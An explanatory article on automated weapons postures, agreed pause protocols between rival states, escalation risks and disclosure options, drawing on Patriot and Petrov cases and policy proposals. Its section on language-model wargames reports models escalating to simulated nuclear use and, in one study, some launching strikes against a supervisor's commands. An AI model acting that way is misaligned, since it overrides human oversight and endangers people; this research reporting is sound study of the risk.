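# Transparency about automated military forces and agreed pauses between rival states

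## What are automated military postures and pause protocols?

For decades, armed forces have automated part of the work of detecting, tracking and firing on targets. Many of these systems have one mode in which the weapon waits for a person to order the shot and another in which it fires by itself. The gun and its radar look the same in both modes, and the crew can switch between them without changing anything a satellite could photograph, so a rival cannot tell by looking which mode is in use or whether it has changed in the last hour. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, treats this as a major hurdle for arms control because outsiders cannot readily observe or inspect a system's autonomous programming.

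An automated military posture is how a state has configured its automated forces at a given time: which functions run without a human decision, where, against what, and under whose authority. A pause protocol is a procedure, agreed in advance, by which two sides suspend or step down named automated functions for a fixed period after a specified trigger. Both are meant to reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through acts whose effect on the other side nobody intended or foresaw. If a state discloses its posture, its rival can take it into account when planning. A pause would give both governments time to find out what an automated system did and whether anyone intended it.

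### The five settings of a posture

Five settings describe a posture: which functions run automatically, how much control humans have, what area it covers, which targets are permitted, and who has the authority to change the mode. These settings apply, for example, to the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy first installed in 1980 as a last defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other weapons.

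Automated weapons systems differ in which functions they perform on their own. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact file, the Phalanx can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target, then assess whether it has destroyed it, all on its own. Other systems let the crew automate only part of this sequence. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, an undated text that appears to come from a Navy training manual, describes the Ship Self-Defense System, which links a vessel's radars, guns, missiles and decoys. The crew can use it only to recommend when to engage, or switch it to automatic mode, in which it fires the weapons, jams the incoming missile's electronics or launches decoys.

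The degree of human control is the setting that gets most of the public attention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, sorts weapons by the operator's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody steers after launch. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon needs no further intervention once somebody has activated it. The Phalanx can operate in either of the first two ways. In manual mode, its computer identifies a threat and displays a "recommend fire" indication, and the operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer does everything, but the operator can override it.

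An operator may have the authority to stop the gun with that override but too little time to use it. According to the training text, less than a minute passes between detecting an anti-ship cruise missile and engaging it. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), a Navy article, explains that the Navy wanted automated responses faster than human reactions.

The vocabulary is also unsettled. The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that this wording expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, so the term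 covers both supervised and unsupervised guns. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, argues that people routinely conflate the narrower terms as well. The American definitions may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year thereafter.

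Diplomats and campaigners often call the human involvement required in the use of force "meaningful human control", but they disagree about what it demands. The American directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the official interpretation, people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it by hand.

Such phrases make poor assurances to a rival. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*) that a revised US targeting doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Both statements could be true, because the doctrine looks ahead while the official was describing the present, and much depends on which decisions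 count as "critical". A foreign navy could not use either statement to predict how a particular gun will behave.

Area and time settings limit where and for how long the automation may act. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete their engagements within a period and a geographic area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get the operator's input. States could also agree to keep autonomous systems out of some places, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner route. CNAS raises this option but notes that the places most in need of such a rule tend to be ones that both sides claim, where holding back can look like giving up the claim.

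The targets a weapon is permitted to attack can change with little visible change to the weapon. The Navy built the Phalanx to counter anti-ship missiles and low, fast aircraft, and a later version, first installed in 1999, added small fast boats, helicopters and drones. Unlike missiles, patrol boats carry crews, so a government whose boats pass close to a ship armed with the Phalanx will want to know whether its automatic mode covers them.

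Who has authority to change the mode is probably the hardest of the five for an outsider to learn. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for ship combat-system manuals, refers to "doctrine" that people enter manually to adjust and select the system's automated reactions. This doctrine seems closer to a set of software rules than to a book of tactics. That description doesn't establish whether a captain may change it alone or needs a fleet commander's permission. Neither does the Pentagon's senior-level review, which concerns whether to develop and field a weapon. Whether a government can keep a promise of restraint depends on its control over whoever sets the mode.

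Put together, the settings make a short record. The one below belongs to an invented warship in two different weeks.

| Setting | Routine patrol | After a warning of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Search, track and recommend | The whole sequence, including firing |
| Human control | In the loop | On the loop |
| Area | The ship's own defensive zone | The same zone, plus that of a nearby tanker |
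| Permitted targets | Incoming missiles | Missiles, aircraft and small fast boats |
| Authority to change the mode | Fleet commander | Ship's captain |

The ship's appearance need not differ between the two columns.

### Other automated forces

The same five settings also apply, though less neatly, to systems much larger than a single gun. At sea, the Phalanx can work alongside Aegis, one such larger system. The U.S. Navy's fact file *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis as automated command and weapons control "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets.

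On land, automated air defence goes back to the late 1950s. According to another CNAS (2021) report, the American SAGE network used reports from radars around the edge of the continental United States to track aircraft and show operators which defences could reach them, and the operators then gave the order to engage. Land-based missile defence today involves the same choice about who gives that order. The United States has also adapted the Phalanx to shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

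For drone groups, a posture would have to describe the group's behaviour as well as each machine's, because the aircraft share data and adapt to threats together. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a December 2025 white paper by a Harvard study group, predicts that future operations will include swarms that suppress enemy defences and munitions that wait in the air and change targets as the battle changes.

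Automated cyber defence detects and blocks intrusions into military networks without waiting for an analyst. Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber capabilities, so its categories are of little help here. The term "area" also has an unusual meaning when applied to software.

Early-warning systems search data for signs of an attack. They don't fire weapons, but they are part of an automated military posture because leaders may act on their reports. CNAS points to false alarms from older warning systems and to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In nuclear forces, early-warning systems are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and links through which a state receives warning of an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use.

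The Soviet Perimeter system is the extreme case. It reportedly had a semi-automated "dead hand" function, meant to ensure retaliation even if an enemy's first strike had killed the leadership. According to CNAS, leaders who feel sure of retaliation have less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning, so ruling out such systems could make a first strike more tempting in a crisis. But a malfunction could lead directly to the use of nuclear weapons with no person involved.

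### The parts of a pause protocol

A pause protocol needs six parts. The trigger is the event or message that starts the pause, such as a collision between two uncrewed boats. The signal is how one side tells the other that the pause has begun. It could be sent through an incident channel, a designated line on which one government warns another of an AI-related accident or an unexplained act. The scope is the functions, forces and places that the pause covers. The fallback mode is how a system operates during the pause, such as firing only on a human order. The duration is how long the pause lasts, and resumption is how it ends, whether automatically, by agreement or on notice from one side.

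A gun like the Phalanx already has a manual mode that could serve as its fallback. Systems that operate out of contact are harder to pause. Militaries value autonomy partly because it lets a drone carry on after it loses its link to its controllers, and CNAS points out that such a drone cannot receive a recall order. In the same way, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after negotiators had signed a treaty to end the War of 1812, because word had not reached them. A protocol would have to exclude systems that operate out of contact, or the two sides would have to program them beforehand to stop or turn back after a set time.

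A pause protocol differs from both a ceasefire and a weapons ban. A ceasefire stops all fighting, whether by people or machines, whereas a pause could start in peacetime and would still let a sailor fire in self-defence. A ban removes a type of weapon permanently. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries have called for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which the United States does not support. A pause would leave the weapons in the arsenal, so a government that rejects a ban could accept a pause without contradiction.

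An emergency switch, such as the Phalanx operator's override, is controlled by one side, which can decide whether to use it without telling anyone. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI already call for ways to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. A pause protocol would add a matching step by the other side and a shared understanding of when both must take it. It would apply to systems already in service, unlike proposals to halt AI development, which concern the training of new models.

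### Transparency, verification and arms control

Transparency here means disclosing a posture or letting the other side observe it. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. A government can be transparent even when others can't verify its compliance, and this is likely with software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that earlier treaties relied on physical measurements that trained experts could validate independently, and that AI systems have no equivalent. CNAS suggests a partial solution in which other states watch how a drone behaves and compare that with the agreed rules, even if its code stays hidden. This works best for rules about conduct in the open, such as keeping a distance, and less well for a gun in automatic mode that has not yet encountered a target.

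Confidence-building measures are usually voluntary steps, such as notifications or hotlines, that reduce uncertainty without limiting forces. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) adds that one state can take them alone. According to Puscas, being voluntary has made these measures harder to verify but has sometimes made states more willing to join. Arms control usually means agreed limits on weapons or their use.

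Writers disagree on whether arms control includes confidence-building measures, largely because some define arms control by its method and others by its purpose. CNAS defines it narrowly, as agreements to forgo developing, fielding or employing certain weapons or applications of them, and calls confidence-building measures "related to, but distinct from" arms control. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes arms control more loosely, as states cooperating to regulate their own weapons technologies. Writers who define it as any cooperation that makes war less likely will also count a hotline. The distinction is unclear even in the CNAS paper, whose list of confidence-building measures includes limits on military readiness and operations.

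A pause protocol falls on the boundary between arms control and voluntary measures. It would temporarily limit operations, and during that time each side would forgo one use of its weapons. The label shapes what governments expect. Arms control invites demands for ratification and inspection, while a voluntary measure can begin with an exchange of letters and end just as easily. Either way, enforcement would probably rest on reciprocity. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* identifies this as the general rule in arms control, where a state that breaks an agreement can expect the others to break it too. If one side broke a pause, the other would switch its own systems back.

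No publicly known agreement in force contains a pause protocol for AI-enabled weapons, though two governments could have arranged one privately. The Belfer Center found in December 2025 that no global agreement regulated military AI, only overlapping sets of non-binding principles. On the public record, the pause protocol is a proposal, and its parts come from older practices: crisis hotlines, rules for warships that meet at sea, and de-alerting, which means changing forces so that they need more time before anyone can use them. CNAS suggests an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, that would supply some of these parts. It would set rules of behaviour for autonomous systems and could include notice of deployments in disputed areas and a hotline for incidents, but as sketched it would not oblige either side to switch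 anything off.

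## How could automated forces start a fight that neither side wants?

Automated forces could start an unwanted fight in three ways. A system can mistakenly fire at something harmless. Two opposing systems can each work as their designers intended and still drive each other into a growing exchange of fire. Or a government can mistake its rival's accident for an attack the rival ordered. All three are forms of inadvertent escalation, and they get worse when machines act faster than people can find out what is happening.

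### Errors by one system

The best-documented errors come from the Patriot, the US Army's land-based air and missile defence system, which destroyed two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Like the Phalanx, the Patriot can either wait for an operator's approval or fire automatically. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where commanders would have tolerated almost any risk. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

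On 22 March 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died, according to FlightGlobal. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Register (2004) reports that the British inquiry blamed a failure in the equipment that identifies aircraft as friend or foe, and inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on their technology.

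As a precaution, commanders then put the Patriot's launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready, but they left the engagement software in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot was killed.

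The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while the Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each real target. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could kill people. The board described the operating protocol as largely automatic and found that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This arrangement suited a heavy missile attack, which did not happen.

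The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less hopeful that this would help, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening in seconds. He thinks a poorly trained crew makes a supervised weapon fully automatic in practice. If he is right, a government could truthfully tell a rival that humans supervise its air defences and still give a misleading picture of how those defences would behave.

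Both Patriot errors ended in inquiries because the victims were on the same side. A warning system can also wrongly report an attack by a rival, as a Soviet one did on 26 September 1983. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) recounts how a satellite reported a missile launch from a US base in Montana, then four more. The system sent the alerts to the Soviet General Staff automatically, but the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had about ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real. He called it a false alarm. Investigators later traced the signals to sunlight reflecting off cloud tops.

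Petrov relied on information the satellite did not have. His briefings had led him to expect a massive American attack, so a warning of five missiles made little sense, and ground radars showed nothing coming. He admitted that his decision was partly a guess. The popular claim that he saved the world assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched on a satellite warning alone, but Soviet forces seem to have prepared mainly to absorb a strike and then retaliate. The case is better evidence that a person can catch a machine's error than that this error would have led to war.

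### Two systems that work as designed

An exchange can also escalate when the only malfunction is the first shot, or when nothing malfunctions at all. CNAS argues that properly functioning AI systems could threaten stability because they follow their programming even when the rules no longer fit the situation. A human officer can interpret an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A commander who relies on an autonomous system has to turn that instruction into fixed rules beforehand, and cannot foresee every encounter.

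In a hypothetical case, two states, East and West, face each other across a narrow strait. Each keeps a screen of armed drones in front of its warships and automated air defences behind them. Neither will fire first, but both have set their systems to return fire. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a CNAS workshop where participants discussed whether states should publicly declare a rule like this, which they called a "shoot second" posture.

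Suppose East and West each use software that launches three weapons for every two it detects coming, to be sure of stopping an attack. Some of these weapons target the incoming ones and others target the drones that launched them, but the other side's sensors count them all as a new attack. If a Western drone fires by mistake, East's systems respond, West's systems respond to that, and the exchange keeps growing, even though both sides are responding to what they detect as an attack.

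Each automatic reply is k times the size of the blow before it. If the first blow has size 1, the first reply has size k, the second k², and the nth kⁿ. In this strait k is 1.5. The table compares that with a more restrained setting of 0.8, with each round taking ten seconds.

| Reply | Seconds since the first blow | Size if k = 1.5 | Size if k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 50 | 7.6 | 0.33 |
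| 10 | 100 | 58 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 120 | 130 | 0.07 |

With k at 1.5, the force grows about 58-fold in ten rounds, which take 100 seconds. An officer who needs two minutes to find out what happened will learn of it as the twelfth reply goes out, with about 130 times the force of the first blow. Changing a single number in the software could lower k to 0.8. The tenth reply would then be only about a tenth of the first blow, and the whole exchange would never add up to more than five times that blow, however long it lasted.

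The two sides may have different settings. If East replies to each blow with 1.5 times the force and West with 0.8 times, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 1.2, so the fight still grows, though more slowly. It would shrink only if West replied with less than two-thirds of the force of each blow. Neither government can work out from its own setting whether a clash would die down, because the answer depends on the product of both. This gives rivals a practical reason to tell each other about their postures.

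Slowing the exchange could also help by giving governments time to talk. If a person had to approve each reply and took five minutes over it, ten rounds, each with 1.5 times the force of the last, would still multiply the force 58 times, but they would take 50 minutes. That might be long enough for one government to telephone the other.

In a real battle, k wouldn't stay constant, because weapons miss, ammunition runs out, and a captain may override the system halfway through. The arithmetic shows how quickly a small excess in each reply can build up, but we can't use it to predict the size of a real battle.

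Jamming could make such a clash harder to stop. Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the workshop, expects many remotely piloted craft to have autonomous functions that start when communications fail. It also expects both sides in a war to try to disrupt each other's links. If West jammed East's drones instead of shooting at them, because jamming seemed milder, the drones might switch to autonomous operation, leaving East unable to recall them.

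Some analysts call such a runaway exchange a "flash war", after the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", in which automated trading played a part. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash wars among the dangers that writers expect from military AI. There is no public record of a flash war, but two friendly systems had a short exchange during the 2003 campaign in Iraq. FlightGlobal reports that an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the Patriot system had targeted the aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board, the battery looked like an enemy missile site. The exchange involved a pilot and stopped after one reply.

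### Accidents that look like orders

When a weapon fires by mistake, the government that owns it may know that nobody ordered the shot, but the government under fire has no direct way to see that. An apology wouldn't prove it was an accident, because a rival that had attacked on purpose could send the same apology to delay the response. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, point out that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of what its owner planned.

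Automation also makes it harder for a rival to tell why a weapon fired. If a crew fired it, the rival can usually assume that somebody on the ship decided to, but an automated system could have fired because of a deliberate order, a fault, or a rule that worked as written in a situation its programmers had not imagined. CNAS warns that systems can be so complex that their users don't fully understand what they will do. Even an honest government might therefore need hours or days to explain what its own weapon did, and its rival could take the silence as a sign of guilt.

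How a government interprets an accident also depends on what it already believes about the other side. A few weeks before Petrov's false alarm, the Soviet Air Force mistakenly shot down a South Korean passenger plane. Russia Matters recalls that the United States condemned a "massacre" by "Soviet aggressors". People made that mistake without AI, and the Americans had good reason to be angry whatever the cause. Still, leaders would view a similar loss caused by an automated battery with the same suspicion. They do not always misread accidents, however. Pakistan did not retaliate when India accidentally fired a missile into its territory in 2022.

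### Why each side automates because the other has

Given these risks, both governments might be better off keeping people in charge of every shot, but rivals can fail to take a course that would suit them both. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), using the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same way. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence website, applies his ideas about crisis stability to AI and identifies faster decisions and reduced human agency as new pressures.

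The same fear could lead commanders in the strait to switch their systems to automatic mode. Suppose East's officers need a minute to approve a shot and West's automatic systems need ten seconds. East's commanders may worry that they will lose the drone screen before anyone can approve a reply, so they switch to automatic mode. West then loses its advantage in speed and has less time to deal with a surprise, which gives its commanders a reason to loosen their rules about when to fire. Both changes are defensive. Because nobody can see from outside which mode a force is using, East might switch merely because it suspects that West has automated.

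Officials have worried about this for years. CNAS quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who asked how America should respond if its competitors fielded "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". CNAS adds that if warfare became too fast for people to follow, leaders could lose the ability both to limit a war and to end it.

The pressure can also lead a government to cut short the testing of its own system if it thinks its rival is about to deploy one, and the rival may then do the same. CNAS calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety and thinks the temptation is greatest just before and during wars. Rushed systems are more likely to make errors, and fear of the other side leaves less time to catch them. The satellite network that misled Petrov's command centre may be a precedent. It entered service in late 1982, less than a year before the false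 alarm, although it was not fully ready.

### Evidence from wargames

Since nobody has seen two large automated forces meet in a crisis, much of the evidence about how people would use them comes from games. In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study based partly on a wargame in which players commanded AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals that the other side wants to calm things down.

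The players also switched their systems between autonomous settings to show resolve, much as a government might once have moved a fleet. In the strait this would be risky, because the rival might not notice the change, or might take it as preparation for an attack. Either way, the side sending the signal would have given its machines more freedom to fire.

RAND called its work exploratory, and one wargame can't show how often escalation would happen. Human wargames have general weaknesses too. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) notes that players have different backgrounds, that organisers seldom have the resources for many repetitions, and that games encourage people to act when real leaders might wait. Players who order an attack also don't kill anyone or have to answer to voters.

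### Evidence from language models

Researchers can repeat games more cheaply by using language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, as the players. When a model plays a president, researchers learn little about the fire-control software on a ship but more about the advice that leaders might receive from AI during a crisis. Defence ministries are already exploring that use.

In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as national decision-makers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start, and that some of the escalation was sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar results with 12 newer models,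 some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands.

Payne (2026) ran a more detailed test in *AI Arms and Influence*, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since succeeded by newer models. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's action before choosing its own.

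The models escalated far more often than human leaders have. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. A model that behaves this way would give poor advice to a government deciding whether to stand its forces down.

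Payne also built accidents into the game. Now and then the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was unintended. One side's moves led to full-scale nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule raised each action to full-scale war. Those accidents were so destructive because GPT-5.2 was already near the top of the escalation scale.

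It is much less clear why the models behave this way. League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated their own crisis between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. In the first version, the AI players avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. The analysts then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. The players used nuclear weapons for more than demonstrations only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

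League and Dawson suspect that the escalation comes more from the goals of the game than from the character of the models. Others blame training text full of writing about coercion and deterrence. The new experiment can't settle the question because it had only a few runs of each version and, unlike Payne's, it let players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. Running one model a thousand times wouldn't settle it either, since every run would have the same bias.

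In at least one comparison, however, an AI team was less aggressive than a human team. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated Taiwan Strait crisis in which each team advised the American side. The humans threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations and sent escorts with shipping through the strait. The AI team's recommendations were more defensive and aimed to minimize confrontation. An AI adviser's effect on a crisis probably depends heavily on the model, its instructions and the people it is compared with.

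Researchers cannot use these experiments to estimate the probability of a real war. They have no record of nuclear exchanges to check a model's behaviour against at the top of the scale. The games also do not pit real radars, weapons and jammed radio links against each other, and the spiral in the strait would arise from those interactions. The experiments are most useful for finding ways a crisis could go wrong, which engineers and officers can then test for in actual equipment.

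### How automation could calm a crisis

Automation may also make some clashes less dangerous, most obviously because no crew dies when a drone is lost. Wargames by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg suggest that losing an uncrewed aircraft provokes less retaliation than losing a crewed one. Leaders can treat the loss as property damage and choose not to retaliate. In the strait example, people seem to choose a lower k when nobody has died.

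The war in Ukraine offers some support from outside the laboratory. Shoker and colleagues observed in 2024 that the reported use of autonomous weapons there did not appear to cause more escalation than remotely piloted drones did. They cautioned that drone strikes in that war already drew frequent retaliation and that there is no agreed line between an autonomous drone and a piloted one. Because the war is already under way, it also can't show whether autonomous drones would help to start a war between states at peace. Shoker and colleagues also raised the possibility that states will use military AI to stay below the threshold for escalation while making a conflict longer and more destructive.

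Machines also don't get tired or frightened. An American general told Hawley's organisation that air-defence duty is "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Software can watch a radar through all those hours and apply the same rule in the last minute as in the first. CNAS notes that AI systems lack fear and the human reluctance to abandon a failing course, but also that AI pilots in simulated dogfights took risks that people would avoid. The absence of fear could therefore make a force steadier or more reckless, depending on what its designers reward.

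Removing automation also carries risks. In 2003, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considers that impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often too little time to ask, though no more missiles arrived after the order. A ship or city under missile attack may be safer with the automatic mode on, and a government that knows its defences will work has less reason to strike first out of fear.

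Better sensors and analysis could also reduce miscalculation. CNAS suggests that if AI gave each side a more accurate view of the other's strength, leaders might foresee the outcome of a conflict and settle it without fighting. But military power increasingly lies in software, which is harder to count than ships or missiles, so AI could instead leave leaders less certain of each other's strength.

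Much of the calming effect depends on who decides how to respond. Lin-Greenberg's players could choose to do nothing after losing a drone. An automatic defence in the strait can hold back only if its programmers have allowed for it, for instance by having an uncrewed boat report a hit without returning fire. A navy can accept that rule more easily for an uncrewed boat than for one with sailors aboard, but it has to set the rule before the first shot.

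## What would rivals tell each other about their automated forces?

A government that wanted to reassure a rival could disclose as little as a general statement about human control or as much as the software that fires its weapons. The table lists these and six other kinds of disclosure, roughly from least to most revealing.

### The ladder of disclosure

| Disclosure | What the rival learns | Misjudgement it could prevent | What an attacker could exploit |
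|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine on human control | Which decisions people keep for themselves | Assuming that every drone may fire by itself | Very little, if the wording is general |
| Testing and approval process | Who approves a new weapon, and after what tests | Assuming that the other side has fielded something untested | Test methods worth copying |
| Marking of autonomous craft | Which craft are acting on their programming | Taking a programmed move for a captain's decision | Which craft to jam or bait |
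| Areas without automated engagement | Where nothing will fire by itself | Treating every approach as dangerous | A safer route for an attack |
| Notice of exercises and mode changes | When behaviour is about to change | Taking a drill for an attack | Hours of slower reactions |
| Accident reports | That nobody ordered a shot | Answering an accident as if it were an attack | A fault to reproduce on purpose |
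| Inventories | How many automated systems there are, and where | Arming against an imagined force | How many decoys would exhaust the defence |
| Rules of engagement and software | How a system would respond in a given situation | Most errors about its settings | Reaction times, blind spots and ways to fool it |

Rivals would learn the most from each other's doctrine about weapons that can fire by themselves but whose crews have orders not to let them. Just Security describes the Altius, an American drone that can carry out a whole attack alone. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it with a human on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on each target. A rival that took apart a captured Altius might well conclude that it needs no human permission to attack. The rival could learn otherwise only from the written policy,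 which can change without any change to the drone.

Doctrine also goes out of date. NDTV reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is not classified, but the only public version dates from 2018, and the Pentagon had already updated it in September 2024.

Governments can describe how they test a weapon without describing the weapon. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* contains Sisson's framework for discussing AI crises and replies from three other members of an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts. In one reply, the American Colin Kahl suggests that the two countries exchange their testing principles and procedures, "not code". CNAS points out that the United States already treats legal reviews of weapons similarly, encouraging other states to carry them out but not sharing its own reviews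 of particular weapons.

Marks on autonomous craft could be paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show a rival the missiles under it, but a light that signals "autonomous" doesn't prove that the craft is autonomous. CNAS adds that "levels of autonomy" are hard to express on a craft with several modes, and that a mark the rival trusted but misunderstood could be as dangerous as no mark at all. A navy could instead reserve one visibly distinct type of craft for one kind of behaviour, just as only some aircraft can carry nuclear weapons. This would make the signal clearer but give the navy less flexibility.

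CNAS thinks areas without autonomous systems would work best where both governments already accept that a region is in dispute and their forces already have ways of keeping apart. An unexpected shot in such an area would give the rival clear evidence that something had gone wrong. The rival could also gather forces in those waters with less to fear.

Kahl proposes that states give notice of peacetime exercises involving drone swarms and other autonomous systems, then report the safety lessons. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the dialogue, suggests that they give notice of deployments and report after operations. Notice of a mode change would go further than either proposal, because it concerns how forces already in place will behave. It would also make a rival less likely to miss a change meant as a signal, like those in the RAND wargame.

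An accident report needs detail to be convincing, but that detail can also expose a weakness to an enemy. Suppose the Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 had hit a rival's aircraft instead. Attributing the accident to "a malfunction" would persuade few people. Explaining how radar interference had created a false missile track would be more persuasive, but it would also give an enemy a reason to try creating one. Governments could share only the category of failure and keep the details private. Sun recommends logging errors by type, separating flaws in the model from unexpected outside causes, and Kahl wants the two countries to agree on a common classification of failures.

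Software is harder to inventory than missiles. Kahl points out that outsiders can barely distinguish a drone with AI from one without it, so a rival could not count the autonomous ones, and an update could change the total overnight. Even an accurate inventory might become dangerous to share once the rival combined it with other information. If East declares that a battery has 16 interceptors ready, West learns little about how to beat it. But if West also knows that the battery fires two at each target, it can work out that eight cheap decoys would empty the launchers.

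If West had East's rules of engagement and software, it could predict whether a clash in the strait would grow or die down. But it could also work out how long East's system waits before firing and what the system ignores, so governments are unlikely to give their code to an enemy. East could provide some of the same reassurance with a much narrower promise that its systems will never launch more weapons than they detect coming, without revealing how they detect them.

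### Proposals from Washington, Geneva and Beijing

The 2021 CNAS paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre lists 13 measures as ideas to examine and gives the drawbacks of each. Scharre had earlier led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09.

Four of the measures are general. Governments could promote norms, as the Pentagon did when it adopted its ethical principles for AI in 2020, support unofficial talks between academics, hold direct talks between their militaries, or agree on a code of conduct. Academic talks carry little risk because the participants can't commit their governments, but this also limits what the talks can achieve. In military talks, officers can ask about a particular drone without the public at home watching, but such talks are hardest to arrange when suspicion is high. A code of conduct could leave a state vulnerable if it held back while its rival cheated.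 Horowitz and Scharre think this is a particular worry for democracies, because their bureaucracies tend to make them keep their agreements.

Another four measures are meant to reduce accidents. Leaders could publicly stress the importance of testing, publish their test procedures, agree on international test standards, and share civilian research on AI safety. All four could also make a rival's weapons work better. A more reliable enemy air defence is less likely to shoot down an airliner by mistake, but it is also more likely to shoot down a bomber in a war. Horowitz and Scharre leave governments to weigh the gain in safety against the military risk.

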